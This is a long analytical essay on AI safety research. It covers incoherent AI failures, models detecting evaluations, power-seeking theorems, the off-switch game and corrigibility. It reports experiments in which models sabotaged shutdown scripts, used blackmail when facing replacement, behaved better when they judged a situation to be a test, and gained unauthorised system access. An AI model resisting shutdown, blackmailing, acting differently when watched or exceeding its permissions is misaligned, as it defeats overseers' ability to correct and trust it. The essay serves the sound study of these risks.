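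Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The models also repaired real software in SWE-bench and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their objectives. The researchers generally collected at least 30 samples for each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten random sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each set.

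In all these tasks, error-incoherence increased with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer samples were considerably more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Safety questions without answer options have no correct answer from which to measure bias, so the researchers measured only how much the answers differed, using numerical representations of the texts. These differences also grew with reasoning length. Sonnet 4 gave a different response to a question about being disconnected in nearly every sample.

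Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the errors became more variable or stayed about the same, though this trend was noisy. Error-incoherence, the share of total error due to variance, can rise while total error falls if bias falls faster than variance. For example, if squared bias drops from 0.30 to 0.075 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, total error falls by more than two-thirds, while error-incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.40.

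The same pattern was clearer when Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests they learned where to go before they learned to follow a long path reliably. In a survey, people also judged animals, humans, organisations and AI models to be less coherent the more intelligent they were, but these rankings may reflect how people use the word "coherent" more than how coherent the subjects are.

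In a test with 320 samples per question from o4-mini on GPQA, averaging the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32 reduced variance in inverse proportion to the group size and left bias unchanged. If bias and variance start out equal, averaging 32 samples cuts error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03 and total error by almost half. Raising the reasoning budget, so that a model thinks for longer, also helped slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. However, an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually cannot undo the action and average over 32 attempts.

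### Whether variable failures rule out a goal

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their measurements support the prediction about accidents better than the one about misaligned goals.

One difficulty comes from the arithmetic. For a result that is either a pass or a failure, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, as in the unit-test example. A policy that fails one time in a hundred therefore scores 0.99, whatever it does in that one run. It might make a random slip or competently carry out a harmful plan. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, many agents worked towards the same unintended end. If such an event happened in one run in a thousand, the measure would class it almost entirely as variance. (This arithmetic does not explain the rise with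 reasoning length. Harder problems have lower pass rates, which would push the score for a single test down.)

Variance can also come from a hidden variable. The total variance of an answer is the average variance within each role plus the variance between the roles' averages. In the example with three roles, all of the variance is between roles. If an evaluator resamples without recording the role, the model will seem to have no definite preference, even though it has one in every conversation. One could partly check for this in the GPQA and MMLU experiments by comparing the variance between the ten sets of worked examples with the variance within each set.

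A system can behave variably while its goal stays constant. A chess program that picks at random among equally good moves tries to win every game, but its play would score as highly variable on a measure of how much texts differ. Conversely, a model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has a large bias but no goal of misleading anyone.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a rival goal had little chance to appear in their tasks. They divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was not meaningful in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate where developers specify the objective badly. Their forecast about misaligned goals therefore depends on how well developers specify objectives, which the experiments did not vary.

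They also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence: systems that optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems. But so are systems that play chess well, and training still produces them. Their stronger reason is that random errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. A robot that drifts a metre left or right at random on each of 100 steps typically ends up about 10 metres off course, but only about a metre off if it can see its position and steer back after each step. How far errors accumulate therefore depends largely on how well an agent notices and repairs its own mistakes. The commercial models in the study all date from the first half of 2025, so repeating the measurements on newer agents, in tasks where mistakes are visible and reversible, would test whether this ability has improved.

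The study shows that leaving sampling noise out of an expected-utility model matters most on long tasks. The model may still predict a policy's average behaviour over many attempts, but a single attempt can differ greatly from that average.

### Whether the model takes the situation for a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. It is the omitted variable that most threatens inferences from test results to real use, because its value changes between the two settings. Testers can cover many wordings and roles, but none of their tests samples the model's behaviour in real use.

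Suppose a policy misbehaves at rate m₁ when it takes the situation for a test and at rate m₀ when it takes it for real. Let h be the share of test runs, and h′ the share of real uses, that it takes for tests. The rate in use exceeds the rate in testing by

(h − h′) · (m₀ − m₁)

The difference between the policy's rate in tests and its rate in real use disappears if the policy cannot tell the two apart, or if it behaves the same way in both. Otherwise, running more tests of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the test rate but does not reduce the difference.

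In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as tests or real use. Given one randomly chosen example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline and 50 per cent for guessing. The models did better on records of agents at work than on chats. The researchers asked the question directly, so the results don't show how often models consider it unprompted.

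In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic measured how Claude Opus 4's behaviour varied with whether it said its situation was real. They gave it a simulated job at a company that planned to replace it, and asked it to consider first whether the scenario was real. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. If a policy with these two rates judged 80 per cent of tests and 20 per cent of equivalent real situations to be tests, and the rest to be real, its blackmail rate would be about 16 per cent in testing and 45 per cent in use.

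That calculation treats the stated belief as the cause of the behaviour. The two might instead share a cause, such as a detail that makes one line of reasoning more natural than another. The statement also may not match what the network represents internally. The framework of Beckers and colleagues requires an intervention. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues intervened by editing the models' written reasoning. Awareness of being tested reduced the frequency of covert rule-breaking, and removing that awareness increased it.

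All three experiments used models from 2025, and both factors may differ in newer models. Developers can reduce h by making tests more realistic, and can avoid the problem altogether by examining real conversations, with suitable privacy protections. Rare failures are then hard to find. If a failure happens in one real conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it.

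## From power-seeking theorems to trained policies

When developers cannot test a policy under the conditions of real use, they may still hope to predict its behaviour from the choices it will face. Several theorems are meant to make this possible for power-seeking, which covers avoiding shutdown, gathering resources and keeping options open. They formalise instrumental convergence, the idea, popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that some means help with so many goals that most capable agents are likely to use them.

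### One outcome against three

Suppose an operator asks the delivery robot to shut down. If it complies, it stays parked for good. If it carries on, it can choose to stay at the depot, the harbour or the station. An observer who knows nothing about the robot's goals might treat the utilities of these four outcomes as independent draws from one continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the ideal agent shuts down with probability 1/4 and carries on with probability 3/4.

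The shape of the distribution does not matter, and the utilities need not be independent. It is enough that ties have probability zero and that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely case. If a robot that carries on can reach n outcomes, the probability that the best outcome is one of them is n/(n + 1).

Training is supposed to break this symmetry. If it makes the shutdown outcome best with probability p, carrying on is best with probability 1 − p, however many outcomes there are. In the symmetric case p is 1/4, but nothing in the argument shows that training would leave it there. Suppose training instils a preference for complying with probability c, and otherwise leaves the utilities as random as before. Carrying on is then best with probability

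(1 − c) · n/(n + 1)

For c = 0.9 and n = 3 that is 0.075. Adding more outcomes can raise it only to 0.1.

### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extend the argument to long chains of decisions. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. A reward function R gives each state a number, and the agent maximises its total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Write V(s) for the highest expected total that the agent can achieve from state s. The power of the state is then an average over reward functions:

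POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that, and the factor in front converts a total into an amount per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A junction that leads to three places where the agent can stay has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. (It is a coincidence that this equals the probability in the example. With rewards between 0 and 10 the power would be 7.5, and the probability would still be 3/4.)

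The theorems count reward functions instead of assuming a distribution over them. For any reward function, the count covers every way of reassigning its values to the states. If the four outcomes have the values 10, 7, 4 and 1, there are 24 assignments, of which six put the 10 on shutdown and 18 put it elsewhere. When Turner and colleagues write that an action is optimal for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every such set of assignments, at least as many favour the action as favour the alternative. This guarantees only that the assignments favouring shutdown never outnumber those favouring avoiding it, which is weaker than the three-to-one ratio in the example. If the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, all the assignments in a set are equally likely, so comparing the counts also compares probabilities.

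The proof depends on a symmetry in the environment. The futures open to an agent that carries on must include a copy of those open to one that shuts down. Swapping the rewards of the two copies then turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on. Turner and colleagues prove their shutdown result for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state, and since they cannot leave the shutdown state, they tend to avoid entering it.

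The theorem's notion of power-seeking includes some harmless behaviour, such as a robot avoiding breaking a vase because a broken vase closes off some futures. The action that leads to more power is also not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet under uniform rewards the first action is optimal only a third of the time because it is a detour. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that most real tasks hide part of the environment, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than an arbitrary one.

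### Decisions that can be retargeted

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, remove the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is n-retargetable from shutdown to carrying on if every parameter that makes it favour shutdown has n rearrangements that make it favour carrying on, and no two of these parameters share any of those rearrangements. Among all the rearrangements of any given parameter, at least n times as many then favour carrying on as favour shutdown. In the robot's case n is 3, which gives the 18 against 6 that the earlier theorem did not guarantee.

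Many imperfect procedures qualify, including one that tries actions at random for a while, estimates their rewards and then keeps to the action that looks best. A procedure that ignores its parameter and picks one of the four outcomes at random also qualifies, and it avoids shutdown three times in four without having any goal. A procedure that shuts down regardless of its parameter does not qualify.

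The theorem can therefore apply to a network only if the training process is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli discuss this for Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare. An early deep-learning algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could have directed it to outcomes elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores the game much more thoroughly, so changing the reward probably could redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable. If so, the retargetability premise comes closer to being true as capabilities improve. But the theorem still counts the rewards that developers might have chosen, and developers who can direct a training process towards almost any outcome can also direct it towards accepting shutdown.

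The prediction also depends on whether the parameter assigns rewards to moves or to final outcomes. Suppose the player has five possible moves at the start of the game and dies unless it moves down. If rewards are assigned to moves, four times as many parameters favour the fatal moves as favour the safe one. If they are assigned to final outcomes, most parameters favour the safe move, because survival leads to far more outcomes. Anyone who applies the theorem to a trained policy needs evidence about whether training shaped the policy's preferences for actions or for outcomes.

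### Goals compatible with training

Training rules out many goals, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the theorems' counting argument still holds for the goals that remain. They define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions under which the trained agent's action is optimal in every state it visited in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, training levels always had a coin at the far end, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" belong to the set. When experimenters placed the coin elsewhere, an agent trained on these levels ran past it.

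Krakovna and Kramar then consider the agent in a new state where one action leads to shutdown. They assume that neither the shutdown state nor any state the agent can reach by avoiding shutdown occurred in training. Training therefore doesn't constrain the rewards of those states, so swapping these rewards gives another goal compatible with training. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal picked uniformly from the compatible ones, which makes this share a probability.

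A state counts towards n only if the agent can expect more than one discounted visit to it. If the agent arrives after k steps and stays there, the number of discounted visits is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). States up to 22 steps away therefore count when γ = 0.9, and states up to 459 steps away count when γ = 0.99.

In this model the agent collects the shutdown state's reward once, whereas it can collect the others repeatedly. The result is therefore sensitive to the assumption that no reward is negative. Suppose the agent can reach either shutdown or any of three other states in one step, γ is 0.9, and rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Staying in one of the three states forever is worth ten times its reward, so shutdown is best only if its reward exceeds ten times the highest of the others, which happens once in 4,000 cases. If the rewards are uniform between −1 and 0 instead, every further step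 lowers the total, and avoiding shutdown is best only 14 per cent of the time. The zero point of utility is arbitrary in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but here adding a constant to every reward can change what the agent does, because it collects fewer rewards if it shuts down.

The assumption of complete novelty matters just as much. If developers include shutdown requests in training and reward compliance, they rule out goals under which the robot should have refused those requests. A request next month may still count as a new state, and the theorem treats its reward as unrelated to anything the robot has learned. That assumption fails for a network that generalises from one request to the next. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes one way compliance might still fail to carry over. A policy with a misaligned goal could comply in training because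 it predicts a penalty for refusing. The high reward it earned would reinforce that goal, and the policy would seek power once it detected that training was over. This mechanism is possible, but it requires the policy to have such a goal already and to plan around the training process.

### Expected-utility maximisers with unknown goals

The three theorems assume rewards that accumulate over time, or parameters of a particular decision procedure. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a more general result. Tarsney's agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes in a finite tree of choices and chance events. Its utility function is random in a loose sense: swapping outcomes does not change the probabilities, every region of possible utility functions has some probability, and the agent is almost certainly not indifferent to everything. Tarsney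 assumes expected-utility maximisation and doubts the argument that exploitation would produce it.

An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If the lotteries available in the weaker position are a proper subset of those in the stronger one, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the stronger. This gives some support to the claim about survival. If a robot that carries on can choose to do nothing, with exactly the same result as being shut down, then carrying on is never worse than shutdown. In the example, carrying on is strictly better with probability 3/4 and equally good otherwise, so a robot that breaks ties at random carries on with probability 7/8. If a position extends the available lotteries in every direction, as extra money or energy might, almost every random agent chooses it.

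An action that offers more options is not necessarily more likely to be chosen. Suppose one action leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and another lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second action offers the first action's probabilities with A and B swapped, plus one more option. But an agent that prefers A to B takes the first action, and one that prefers B to A takes the second. If the two preferences are equally likely, each action is still chosen half the time.

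Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of all such agents. With four outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An easy-to-please agent, with utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for the other three, has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. A hard-to-please agent, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the other three, has an expected utility of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which position gives more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals, which the observer is assumed not to know.

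The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every maximiser would want it if it were easy to get. Suppose the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, and an attempt to gain absolute power either succeeds or leads to the worst outcome. An agent that can expect 0.2 without trying would accept up to an 80 per cent chance of failure, while one that can expect 0.95 would accept at most 5 per cent. Tarsney concludes that we can learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about agents in a world where many others hold power and pursuing it is risky.

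### Gallow, Thorstad and the replies

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, studies an agent with randomly selected desires and finds that rationality biases its choices towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. These biases can conflict, because an agent that keeps its options open often faces a less predictable future.

The one-against-three example shows how much this can matter. Suppose shutdown still has a certain outcome, but each of the robot's three routes leads by chance to one of several equally likely outcomes. With independent uniform utilities and two outcomes per route, the probability that carrying on is best falls from 0.75 to 0.675. With ten outcomes per route it is about 0.58, and with very many it approaches 1/2, because averaging pulls each route's expected utility towards 1/2. Other distributions can reverse the result.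 Suppose 90 per cent of outcomes have utility 1 and the rest 0, and each route leads to one of 100 equally likely outcomes. A route is then worth about 0.9, so the robot prefers shutdown whenever shutdown has utility 1, and carrying on is best only 10 per cent of the time. If only 10 per cent of outcomes have utility 1, carrying on is best 90 per cent of the time.

Critics object that Gallow's distribution over desires makes an agent's satisfaction with one possible world uninformative about its satisfaction with any other. Real agents usually value similar worlds similarly. The objection is reasonable, but allowing for this similarity doesn't consistently favour power-seeking. If the outcomes along one route resemble each other, averaging no longer pulls the route's value towards the middle, and the figure moves back towards 3/4. If the depot, the harbour and the station are all much alike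 to the robot, three options amount to one, and the figure falls towards 1/2. In discussion, Gallow accepted that the distribution is the natural place to object, and asked which other distribution would support the claim about power. That seems the right question, because critics who defend instrumental convergence by rejecting random goals need to propose an alternative.

The bias towards preserving desires is disputed too. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Tarsney's model does not address the issue because it assumes an agent that is certain its utilities will never change.

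David Thorstad objects, in Tarsney's summary, that the theorems from reinforcement learning do not establish what people use them to show and do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. For example, a theorem that covers both sparing a vase and seizing a power station, because each keeps futures open, does not show how often agents seize power stations. Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems rest on narrow assumptions about goals and environments, but replies that the general claim is partly true and that his own results isolate the true part. He also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would defer to any of the others, each of them can bring about any topping. Seeking power disempowers others only when the agents want different things and do not defer to each other.

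### What a network has to have in common with the model

Each of these results applies to a particular trained policy only if three assumptions hold, and evidence for one assumption is not evidence for the others.

The power-seeking theorems apply to a trained policy only if it makes decisions by comparing outcomes, at least about shutdown. A policy that has learned the rule "stop when the operator asks" stops regardless of how many outcomes it could reach by continuing. Testers can check whether a policy compares outcomes by varying what it could achieve if it continued and recording whether its decision changes.

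A trained policy's possible goals also have to be distributed as the theorem assumes, but developers don't draw goals at random. The relevant distribution is over the goals that the training process produces, and researchers can in principle sample it. They could train 100 copies with different random starting weights and data orders, then count the copies that refuse to shut down. If none did, they could be 95 per cent confident that the process produces refusal in fewer than 3 per cent of copies. The result would cover only the kinds of request they tested, but it would estimate 1 − p directly, which counting permutations can't do.

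Finally, the options in the model have to resemble the policy's real ones. If a modeller splits each of the robot's three outcomes into a hundred variants that differ only in where it parks, n rises from 3 to 300 and the formula gives 99.7 per cent. But a robot that does not care where it parks still has three options, so the true figure is 3/4. A policy also cannot pursue options it does not know about. Turner and colleagues give the example of a state that leads to three others, one through an astronomical number of actions and the other two through a single action each. An agent exploring at random is very unlikely to find those two. If an agent could reach five outcomes but knows how to reach only three, its power under uniform rewards is 3/4 rather than 5/6. An agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2.

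The shutdown outcome needs the same care. Suppose the robot wants a parcel delivered, and a second robot will take over its round if it is shut down. Carrying on helps compared with nobody delivering the parcel, but it may not help at all compared with the second robot delivering it. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments of Bostrom's type need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and the choice of comparison is one reason why.

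We can put the uncertainties together. Let m be the probability that the policy chooses by results in the relevant situation, and h the probability that it refuses shutdown if it does not, perhaps from a habit. With p as before, now for policies that do choose by results, the overall probability of refusal is

m · (1 − p) + (1 − m) · h

If m is 1 and p is 1/4, this is 0.75. If m is 0.5, p is 0.9 and h is 0.02, it is 0.06. The theorems give 1 − p only under their assumptions about goals and options, and they don't give m or h.

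### Experiments on shutdown and resources

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave language-model agents simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down once the agent asked for the next problem. Some agents edited or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. In early runs, OpenAI's o3 did so 7 times in 100, despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. The highest rate across models and wordings was 97 per cent.

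Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, examined the same environment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The agent had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but could not follow both. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the problems as its main task and the shutdown as an obstacle to them. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added to the instructions that complying with shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped sabotaging the shutdown.

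The Palisade team then tried clearer instructions of their own. Resistance generally fell, but Grok 4 and o3 still sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in some versions. Models also resisted more when told they would never run again. Surprisingly, they complied less when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most authoritative instructions. Ambiguity therefore explains much of the behaviour, but perhaps not all of it. The effect of "never run again" could come from a preference for continued operation, or from the many stories in the training data in which a machine resists being shut down.

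On resource-seeking, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami (2025) placed agents in a simulated world where they used energy, died if it ran out, and could gather, share or attack. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked others for their energy more than 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure through a lethal zone, compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent. Here too the task is open to interpretation, because a world with energy, death and attacks closely resembles a survival game, and a model may play it as one.

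In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which took place outside any simulation of this sort, agents in a cyber evaluation gained access to systems they had no permission to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Access was useful for the task, which is the pattern instrumental convergence predicts. But the agents were pursuing one goal in one environment, so the incident does not show how many goals would lead agents to seek such access.

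### Why a matching result is weak evidence

The formula n/(n + 1) gives the share of goals under which an agent refuses, so none of these refusal rates, which are shares of runs, estimates it. A single maximiser with fixed utilities and no ties, facing the same options each time, would refuse in every run or in none. Since o3 refuses in 7 runs out of 100, either something that varies between runs influences the decision, or the policy is not maximising a fixed utility function over these outcomes.

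Rival explanations also predict similar rates of sabotage. Suppose that, under the original instructions, a model would sabotage the script with probability 0.75 if it had a random goal and 0.8 if it merely prioritised the mathematics problems. One act of sabotage then slightly favours the second explanation, and a hundred more runs of the same kind would do little to support the first. Clarifying the instructions is a much better test, because a model that misread its priorities has a reason to change its behaviour, whereas a model with an unrelated goal does not. Another test would be to tell the model that a second agent will finish the problems after the shutdown. If the model believed this and wanted only to get the problems done, it should stop resisting.

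To test the count itself, researchers would need to compare many policies trained towards different goals and vary how many outcomes remain open to a policy that refuses. If the symmetric model is right, the share of policies that refuse should be 1/2 with one such outcome, 3/4 with three and 9/10 with nine. Policies that pick an outcome uniformly at random would produce the same shares, so researchers would also have to give each policy the same choice repeatedly and check whether it always picks the same outcome, as a maximiser would.

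## When a small departure overturns a safety conclusion

The power-seeking theorems predict trouble, but researchers have also used ideal agents to argue that a suitably designed system would be safe. A developer who relies on such a result needs to know how far the real system can depart from the ideal before the result fails. Suppose the ideal agent prefers the safe action to the unsafe one by a margin M, and each unit of departure reduces that margin by at most C. After a departure of size ε, the agent still prefers the safe action as long as

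C · ε < M

If M is large, the conclusion weakens gradually and fails at a point we can calculate. If the ideal agent is exactly indifferent, M is zero and the smallest departure in the wrong direction overturns the conclusion. Sometimes no finite C exists, because a tiny change in the environment gives the agent a new option.

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, model shutdown as a set of safe states that an agent can never leave. Suppose every policy with a total reward within ε of the maximum reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that if the environment changes slightly, every policy within ε/2 of the new maximum does so in fewer than N + 1 steps, unless it "plays dead" by going to a state that closely resembles a safe one but has a way out. Over one step, for example, a parking bay that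 a robot has a 0.001 probability of leaving is almost the same as permanent shutdown, but over 1,000 such steps the robot has a 63 per cent chance of getting out.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to maximise a person's utility, though it is uncertain what the person wants. The robot can act at once and bypass the person's control, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or press the off switch.

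Suppose the delivery robot can leave a parcel with a neighbour, which is worth +10 to the customer with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A customer who always judges correctly will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for the customer's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

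If the customer makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 10 × q = 6 − 10q

Deferring has an expected-utility margin of 4 − 10q over acting at once, where q is the error rate, so deferring is better until q reaches 0.4. At an error rate of 0.1, the margin is still 3. The margin shrinks gradually as q rises, although the robot's behaviour changes suddenly at the threshold.

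If a robot gives the action a probability p of being good, where p is at least a half, the margin is 10(1 − p − q). The robot therefore defers only to someone whose error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. At p = 0.99, the customer has to be right more than 99 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge, and any human error makes it prefer to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this implication in some cases, such as that of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which they think should not offer the toddler an off switch.

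They also give a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's utility U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let h(U) be the probability that the person allows the action, and h′ its slope. The margin for waiting over the better alternative is

σ² · E[h′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

where a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person responds strongly to utility. The second is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. Suppose h(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/5)) and μ = 2. With σ = 10, the robot gains about 2.1 by waiting. With σ = 1, waiting costs it about 0.8.

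*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that neither the bell curve nor this pattern of human error is typically realistic. It solves the game for any belief and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. A single error rate can mislead because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.96 and −100 with probability 0.04, and the supervisor errs in 2 per cent of cases. If every error allows a disaster, the errors reduce the expected value by 2 units. If every error blocks a good action, they reduce it by 0.2.

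The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from their response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, investigate and decide for itself. In the parcel example, suppose the robot can search the customer's old messages and reach the right verdict 95 per cent of the time. After a favourable verdict, it gives the action a 97 per cent chance of being good. It would then defer to the customer only if the customer's error rate were below about 3 per cent.

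### A wrong prior or reward model

The robot chooses by its own estimates of p and q, which may be wrong. Suppose the true values are 0.6 and 0.1, so waiting is worth 5 and acting 2. A robot that overestimates p still waits as long as its estimate is below 0.9. If its estimate is 0.95, it acts, and the customer is worse off by 3 on average than if it had waited. The result therefore holds when the prior is moderately overconfident but fails when the prior almost rules out harm.

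*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a mistake in the reward model can do more damage. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework that includes the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a machine does not know whether a parameter θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely. The true value of a risky action is 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. A safe alternative is worth 1, and shutdown is worth 0. With probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error, and the machine uses 2 + 52θ instead.

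With that error, the risky action appears to be worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than the alternatives, so nothing the machine learns about θ can make shutdown look best. If a person orders a shutdown, the machine treats the order as a human error and continues. The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

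Carey then tries hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order, which lets the person ask for the safe alternative and shut the machine down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine may avoid the state in which the shutdown button works. Another repair is Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference, which rewards the machine for shutting down with exactly what it would have expected from continuing. The machine then has no preference between the two, so a tiny difference in reward can decide what it does. If avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward, the machine permits the shutdown and the average is again 0.9. If avoiding the button slightly increases its reward, perhaps because it can reuse the button's hardware, the machine does so and the loss of 50 recurs.

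Checking the machine's model against human choices may not reveal the error either. Carey describes a machine that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly but always performs the bad one. Carey recommends a shutdown module that is small enough to verify separately and works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that the difficulty can arise even without programming errors. It proves that no single reward function, summed over time, makes a maximiser satisfy five standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. It proposes separate rewards for safety and for the task, with safety always taking priority. But absolute priority is another exact condition. Suppose training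 instead produces a policy that weights safety 1,000 times as heavily as the task. The policy will then prefer an action that reduces the safety score by 0.001 and raises the task score by 2, because the weighted safety loss is only 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

### What corresponds to the robot's uncertainty

The robot in the game has a probability distribution over what the person wants and revises it when the person responds. A trained policy outputs probabilities of actions, not of what the person wants. If it leaves parcels with neighbours 60 per cent of the time, it may only be sampling at random. A language model can state a probability that the customer will approve, but this can be badly inflated, as it was when Barkan and colleagues offered models programming contracts.

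Ordinary training can produce deference without any such distribution. If trainers score the outcomes of both acting and waiting, waiting earns 6 − 10q on average and acting earns 2. The updates then strengthen waiting. The network does not need to represent the mixture of good and bad cases, because that mixture is in the training data. If nobody presses the switch in training and each action receives one averaged score, the updates no longer favour waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average reward were certain.

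Testers can check for the game's mechanism by varying how clear the customer's wishes are and how reliable the supervisor is. A policy that works like the robot should defer less as either its confidence or the supervisor's error rate rises, with a threshold near q = 1 − p. If its deference doesn't change with either, it probably follows a habit of asking. Such a habit could be safer than the calculation, because Carey's sign error would not remove it. But the theorem would then give no reason to expect the habit to continue in unfamiliar situations.

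### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, tries to avoid the knife edge of exact indifference. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short and a long period of operation, making the long one slightly better will usually lead it to prefer the long one. It might then resist shutdown. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have the kind of preferential gap that he also defends against money pumps. The condition, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

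1. The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.
2. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.

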